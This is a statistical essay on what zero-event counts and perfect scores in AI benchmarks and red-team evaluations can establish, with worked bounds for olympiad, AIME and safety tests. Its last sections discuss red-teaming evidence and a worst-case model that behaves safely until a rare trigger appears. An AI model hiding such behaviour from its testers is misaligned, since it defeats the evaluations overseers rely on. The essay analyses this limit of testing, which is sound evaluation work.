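### How survey statisticians handle zero

Health surveys also have this problem because they often sample people in clusters and look for rare conditions. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) proposes a modified binomial interval for such data. In limited simulations, this interval had better coverage than intervals that assume a normal or Poisson distribution. The paper applies it to HIV infection and cocaine use.

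The method, now usually called the Korn–Graubard interval, adjusts the sample size in much the same two steps as the Wilson interval that Anglin recommends, but uses the adjusted size in the exact binomial formula. By default, the SAS software caps the adjusted size at the actual number of observations.

When a sample contains no events, there is no design effect, so the sample size can't be divided by it. The program described in *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019), which applies the publication standards of the US National Center for Health Statistics, uses the full sample size in that case. In one example, none of 376 sampled doctor visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure. The program gives an upper limit of 0.98 percent, the two-sided exact bound for 376 independent visits.

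The survey sampled the visits in clusters, so they were not independent. In another of Ward's examples, 440 visits by Hispanic women aged 65 or over had an effective sample size of 119, a design effect of 3.7. If the men's visits had the same design effect, their upper limit would be 3.6 percent. The standards partly allow for this by calling for a statistician to review any estimate of exactly zero that has a narrow interval.

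In an evaluation with many seeds, the same convention sets n to m × k, which gives the fixed-set bound. An evaluator who ran survey software on the table of 300 zeros and read the result as a bound for new problems would report a bound that is too low by a factor of nearly ten.

### Assumptions that remain

Statisticians call the two proofs distribution-free because they work for any pattern of event rates. They still require the data to meet other conditions.

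The bound for new problems assumes that the sample is representative. Nadaf cites Betley and colleagues, who found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they selected but only 6 percent of the time on a set of 48. A rate depends heavily on which questions are asked, and the formula does not correct for how they were selected. If the problems in an evaluation are less likely to trigger the event than the problems users bring, the true rate in use can be well above the bound.

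The problems also have to be independent of each other. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tested how often a fault-detection procedure reports a fault in a component that has none, using a simulated decision-making system with 24 components, each under three levels of demand. The procedure made no such error on any of the 20 components with enough data, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the error rate. Counting each combination of component and demand level separately gives 0 out of 54 and a bound of 5.4 percent, but this treats results from the same component as independent.

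Zhu and Chang base their main claim on the 20 components and report the lower figure only as a description, because results from the same component under different demand may be related. Both bounds are below the 20 percent limit they set in advance. With a limit of 10 percent, the outcome would have depended on the choice of unit. They also do not treat the experiment's 3,456,000 simulated episodes as independent observations. Doing so would have made almost any bound look very small.

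Another way to get n wrong is to count components without enough data as zeros. Including the four such components here would have lowered the bound from 13.9 to 11.7 percent without any evidence about them. Similarly, a crashed run or a response the grader can't read is a missing result and should not count as a zero.

Finally, the grader has to recognize the event. If it detects only a share s of events, a count of zero limits the rate of detected events, s × f̄, so the evaluator must divide the bound by s. With 30 problems, the bound rises from 9.5 to 11.9 percent if the grader catches 80 percent of events, and to 19 percent if it catches half. If the grader always misses one kind of event, a count of zero gives no information about that kind.

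The definition of the event matters in the same way. Nadaf's judge, a language model, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so a harmful but garbled answer did not count. The judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the count depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score.

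### Reporting several zeros together

Safety evaluations often cover several categories of harm, and a developer may report a zero for each. Each 95% upper bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time. If a report gives ten such bounds for independent categories, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The usual correction divides the 5 percent among the bounds. With ten categories, each gets 0.5 percent, and the bound is

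1 − 0.005^(1/n), or about 5.3/n.

With 10 categories of 30 problems each, a zero count in a category supports an upper bound of 16.2 percent if the bounds must hold for all categories together with 95 percent confidence, compared with 9.5 percent for one category alone. The correction changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3 plus the natural logarithm of the number of categories, so even 100 categories raise it only to 7.6.

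The correction must include every category the evaluator examined, not just those with a zero. Suppose an evaluation has 40 categories with 30 problems each, and the true event rate is 8 percent in all of them. About three categories will show no events by chance (40 × 0.92³⁰ = 3.3). Reporting only those three, each with the ordinary upper bound of 9.5 percent, would make them look safer than the rest. Correcting for all 40 categories raises the upper bound to about 6.7/n.

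No correction is needed if the evaluator decides in advance to claim that no category has an event rate above 9.5 percent, and to do so only if all ten categories have a count of zero. If some category did have a higher rate, it would have a count of zero less than 5 percent of the time, so the evaluator would wrongly make the claim less than 5 percent of the time. The correction is necessary when the evaluator would have reported a bound for each category regardless of the results in the others.

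The upper bound on the average event rate across categories is much smaller than the bound for a single category. If ten categories with 30 problems each all show zero events, the inequality used for the fixed-set target applies with categories in place of problems. The upper bound on the average of the ten rates is 1.0 percent, because all 300 problems count towards it. This bound doesn't rule out a much higher rate in a single category.

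## What does a score of 100 percent establish?

A perfect score on m randomly drawn problems establishes, with 95 percent confidence, an average success rate of at least 0.05^(1/m) on new problems of the same kind. For 30 problems, the bound is 90.5 percent. This is the calculation for a count of zero, with failures as the events. Running more seeds on the same problems does not raise the bound, because it depends on the number of problems.

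| Problems, all solved | 95% lower bound on the success rate for new problems |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

These bounds are one-sided, so two-sided limits are slightly lower. A near-perfect score gives almost as high a bound, with a one-sided lower bound of 85 percent for 29 correct answers out of 30.

### Six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad

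The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for people under 20, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), said that their AI models had scored 100 percent, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its model's solutions to the organisers for grading.

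Chen (2026) explains in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that an IMO solution has to be a complete proof, so a correct final answer is not enough. Each success is therefore better evidence of mathematical ability than a correct number on a short-answer test. But six successes still give a lower bound of only 61 percent on the success rate. Treating the 42 points as 42 trials would give 93 percent, which is wrong because all seven points for a problem depend on one proof.

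The year before, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, equivalent to five complete solutions. A model that solves 90 percent of such problems would have a 53 percent chance of solving all six and a 35 percent chance of solving exactly five. So the rise from 35 to 42 points could be luck, even if the two years' problems were equally hard.

The Standard also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four other models and reported 42 points for each. This is further evidence that current models can solve these six problems. It is much weaker evidence that they can solve next year's problems, because every model answered the same six.

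The problems are also not a random sample, because the organisers choose them to cover several fields and a range of difficulty. If each of the six places is a random draw from its own type of problem, the 61 percent bound still holds for future olympiads set in the same way, by the arithmetic–geometric mean inequality. It may not hold for other kinds of mathematics.

### One model, two scores on the AIME

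OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro both scored 100.0 percent on the 30 AIME problems of 2025 without tools. The lower bound for new problems of this kind is 90.5 percent. An earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 94.0 percent. A single pass through 30 problems cannot produce that score, since 28 correct answers give 93.3 percent and 29 give 96.7 percent, so OpenAI evidently averaged several runs for the earlier model.

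The announcement does not give the number of runs per problem, and the lower bound on the model's average success rate on the 30 listed problems depends on that number. The bound is 90.5 percent with one run per problem, 98 percent with five, and 99 percent with ten.

An independent test of GPT-5.2 on the same problems gave 99.0 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*. With ten runs per problem, the number Artificial Analysis used in autumn 2025, that score would mean three wrong answers in 300. A model with an average success rate of 99 percent on these problems would have at most a 74 percent chance of making no mistakes in one pass, 22 percent in five passes, and 5 percent in ten. The difference between the two scores could therefore easily be due to chance if OpenAI ran the problems only a few times. If it ran them many times, a difference in test conditions becomes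 a more likely explanation.

Neither score holds for harder mathematics. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers and 14.6 percent of those in the fourth, even with a Python tool for calculations.

### Solving a problem once and solving it reliably

A perfect score can be evidence that the model has solved every listed problem, that it solves them reliably, or that it would solve new ones. The table compares the evidence from running 30 problems with one seed and with ten seeds.

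| Claim | 30 of 30 correct, one seed each | 300 of 300 correct, ten seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| The model has solved every listed problem at least once | Observed | Observed |
| Average success rate on the listed problems | At least 90.5% | At least 99.0% |
| Success rate on the least reliable listed problem | At least 5% | At least 74% |
| Average success rate on new problems | At least 90.5% | At least 90.5% |

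As the third row shows, one success is weak evidence of reliability. A model that solves a problem only 5 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of solving it on its single run. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent for each problem, the evaluator would need 299 seeds per problem, or 8,970 runs in total, all successful.

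The 74 percent bound holds for all 30 problems at once without a correction for multiple claims, because the evaluator makes the claim only if every run on every problem succeeds.

### Best-of-k scores and majority votes

Some perfect scores are measured by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Peng and colleagues use it alongside a stricter measure, pass^k, which counts a task only if all k attempts succeed. A developer can also let the model answer many times and submit its most common answer.

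Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.8 on each of 30 problems. Its chance of a perfect score depends heavily on the scoring rule:

| How the evaluator scores each problem | Chance of 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1% |
| Most of 15 attempts correct | 88% |
| At least one of five attempts correct | 99% |
| All five attempts correct | Almost zero |

A perfect majority-vote score fairly describes a product that always votes over 15 answers. The bound of 90.5 percent then applies to the whole voting procedure, not to a single answer. Voting also lowers accuracy on some problems, because when the model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely.

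A best-of-k score is useful when someone can recognise a correct attempt and discard the others, as a programmer can by running each candidate program against tests. D'Oro and colleagues object to using pass@k for agents that operate software, because a failed attempt changes the state of the application. An agent that sends money to the wrong person on its first attempt has done harm even if its second attempt succeeds.

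Pooling the successes of many runs raises the total further. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems in one evaluation, while all runs to date had together solved 17. Even if the pooled count reached 48, there might still be no single model that could solve all 48 in one run.

### Perfect scores do not rank models

Models of quite different ability can get a perfect score on a small test. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.95 gets 30 out of 30 about 21 percent of the time. If ten such models take the test, at least one gets a perfect score about 91 percent of the time.

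| Success rate on each problem | One model gets 30 of 30 | At least one of ten models does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 21% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 74% | More than 99.9% |

The ordinary lower bound of 90.5 percent does not apply when a reader hears only about the best of the ten models. Ten models that each have a success rate of 90 percent would produce at least one perfect score about a third of the time. Dividing the 5 percent error among the ten models to account for this selection lowers the bound to 84 percent. Selecting among runs has the same effect. If a developer runs a model with a success rate of 95 percent through the exam five times and publishes the best result, the published score will be perfect 70 percent of the time.

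A perfect score is also weak evidence that a model is better than one that makes a few mistakes. If each model is run once on 30 problems, and model A solves them all while model B misses one, they disagree on a single problem and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1. Every disagreement favours A because it has no failures, but B has to miss at least six problems before the p-value falls below 0.05. A score of 25 out of 30 is therefore not significantly worse than a perfect score.

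GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro both score 100 percent on the AIME, but on BrowseComp, a test of web research, OpenAI reports 65.8 percent for Thinking and 77.9 percent for Pro. The AIME could not have shown any advantage for Pro, because Thinking had already answered every question correctly.

Selection inflates scores below 100 percent too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this effect, known as the winner's curse: the model at the top of a ranking is usually there partly because it was lucky. They examined 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where two models shared first place with 79.2 percent. Their method works as follows:

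1. Draw a random sample of the tasks with replacement, using fewer than the full 500.
2. Rank the models on that sample and note how far the winner's score exceeds its score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat thousands of times, average the excess, and scale it down to allow for the smaller sample.

The estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so the estimated inflation was larger than most of these gains. The method placed 13 models in a leading group but could not determine their order from the data. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

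The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark with 30 tasks would have about four times as much as one with 500, all else equal. However, the method fails when one model has a perfect score. That model scores 100 percent in every resample, so it never exceeds its original score, and the correction can be zero no matter how much luck contributed to that score.

### Faulty answers, memorised tasks and test conditions

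All these bounds assume that the grading is correct, that the problems are new to the model, and that the test conditions match those the claim describes. The intervals do not account for the error that arises if any of these assumptions is false.

Answer keys contain mistakes, especially for hard problems. Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath's fourth tier in June 2026, but it had already found faults in two of the tier's problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, which should have received credit for solving both. On a set of 48 problems, two are worth about 4 percentage points.

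Those faults made a model look worse than it was. If an answer key contains an error, a model that solves every problem correctly cannot score 100 percent. A perfect score on such a set is a warning sign, because the model must have given the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps after seeing it in training. A lenient grader makes a model look better than it is. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model gets full credit for the correct number even if its reasoning was faulty.

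Memorisation can produce a perfect score without any ability to solve new problems. D'Oro and colleagues showed this with a script of about one megabyte that replayed the clicks and keystrokes recorded from a frontier model's successful attempts at each task, without using any information from the screen.

| Benchmark | Frontier model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
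| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from the same screen every time, so a script that replays recorded clicks usually still works. On DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark of imitation phone apps, the configurations vary, and the script nearly always fails.

They also prove that, if the software always responds in the same way, the script's expected score equals the original model's pass@k. The script succeeds on a task exactly when at least one of the k recorded attempts did. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time on each of 30 fixed tasks, a script built from 20 recorded attempts per task has a 98 percent chance of a perfect score. The formula would then give a lower bound of 90.5 percent for new tasks, even though the script could not adapt if a button moved.

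New problems are the best protection against memorisation. At the 2026 IMO, companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. The 2025 AIME problems had been public for about ten months when OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, so memorisation is harder to rule out.

Comparing scores on private problems with scores on problems available to the developer can also help detect memorisation. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 FrontierMath problems in Epoch AI's test. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 and ten of the 20 that Epoch had kept private. Memorisation should have produced a higher success rate on the 28, and Epoch found no evidence of memorisation. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

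Finally, a score depends on the model's settings and tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 34.5 percent without tools and 45.5 percent with web search and Python. OpenAI ran its evaluations at the maximum available reasoning effort, with a few exceptions, and notes that output in its research environment may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A perfect score under those conditions does not guarantee one at the default settings.

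Leaving out problems also limits what a perfect score establishes. In the same announcement, OpenAI left out 40 of the 237 tasks in SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, because they did not run on its systems. A model that solved all 197 remaining tasks could still score as low as 83 percent on the full set.

### When a perfect score means no harmful answers

In safety testing, the equivalent of a perfect score is a test in which the model gives no harmful answers. Red-team evaluations try to provoke such answers with requests that the model should refuse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief that a model is safe.

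The comparison is between an unacceptable harm rate, p, and an acceptable rate half as high. The probability that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n at the unacceptable rate and (1 − p/2)^n at the acceptable one. The ratio of these probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio near 1 means that a clean result was about equally likely at either rate.

AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 percent, the ratio is 0.07, so someone who thought both rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50 to 7 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44 percent. A perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

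Kaur's impossibility result turns this calculation around. Suppose an evaluator can afford at most N prompts and wants a clean result to multiply the odds of the higher rate by τ or less. This is possible only if p is above roughly

−ln τ/(N × (1 − r)),

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. With 100,000 prompts and both τ and r equal to one half, the limit is about 1 in 72,000. If the unacceptable rate is lower than that, no set of prompts within the budget can halve the odds by producing no harmful answers.

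The proof assumes that the trials are approximately independent, that the rule for judging harm stays fixed, and that the budget caps the number of trials. The limit also depends on the standard of evidence, and rises to about 1 in 22,000 if the odds must fall tenfold instead of by half. "Impossible" therefore means impossible for a given budget and standard. Finding no harm in 100,000 independent prompts would still support an upper bound of 0.003 percent on the harm rate. Kaur acknowledges this and describes the mathematics as a consequence of the rule of three.

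Red-teaming can still be useful despite this result, because a skilled tester who adapts each request to the previous answers may learn far more per attempt than one who uses a fixed list. In Kaur's illustration, a whole campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts at p = 0.1 percent. These success rates are invented, and measuring the 90 percent rate requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The campaign also counts as one trial, however many messages the tester sends.

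Independence is often doubtful for fixed prompts too, because writers may produce many of them from one template. With 25 prompts per template and an ICC of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which reduces 520 prompts to an effective sample size of about 153. The upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 1.9 percent. Kaur treats this only as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

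Even a correct, low bound is compatible with many failures once a model has many users. At a failure rate of 0.57 percent, a million requests like those in the test would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. If the true rate were 0.01 percent, they would still produce about 100, yet the model would pass all 520 prompts 95 percent of the time.

Real requests may also differ from the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip. If a condition occurs in 0.1 percent of test inputs, a random sample of 520 has a 59 percent chance of missing it entirely, and about 3,000 inputs are needed for a 95 percent chance of including it.

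Srivastava's proofs concern the worst case, a model that behaves exactly like a safe one until a rare trigger appears. They show that a perfect score cannot rule out such a model, but not that such models are common. An evaluator who knows what real users ask can reduce the problem by testing those kinds of requests more often.

### The failure rates that a perfect score excludes

A perfect score is good evidence against high failure rates. A model that could solve only half of all olympiad problems would solve six out of six just 1.6 percent of the time. Its chance of solving 30 out of 30 would be less than one in a billion, and even a model with an 80 percent success rate would solve all 30 only about once in 800 attempts. A perfect score on a fair sample of 29 problems is enough to exclude a failure rate of 10 percent.

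A perfect score also establishes that a model can solve the problems at all. If the grading is sound and the problems are new, a single correct proof refutes the claim that the model cannot solve that problem. This matters most for abilities that critics thought were out of reach, and for dangerous abilities, where one success may justify precautions.

A perfect score on 30 problems barely helps to distinguish a very low failure rate from zero. A model that fails once in 1,000 problems gets 30 out of 30 about 97 percent of the time, and a model that never fails gets it every time.
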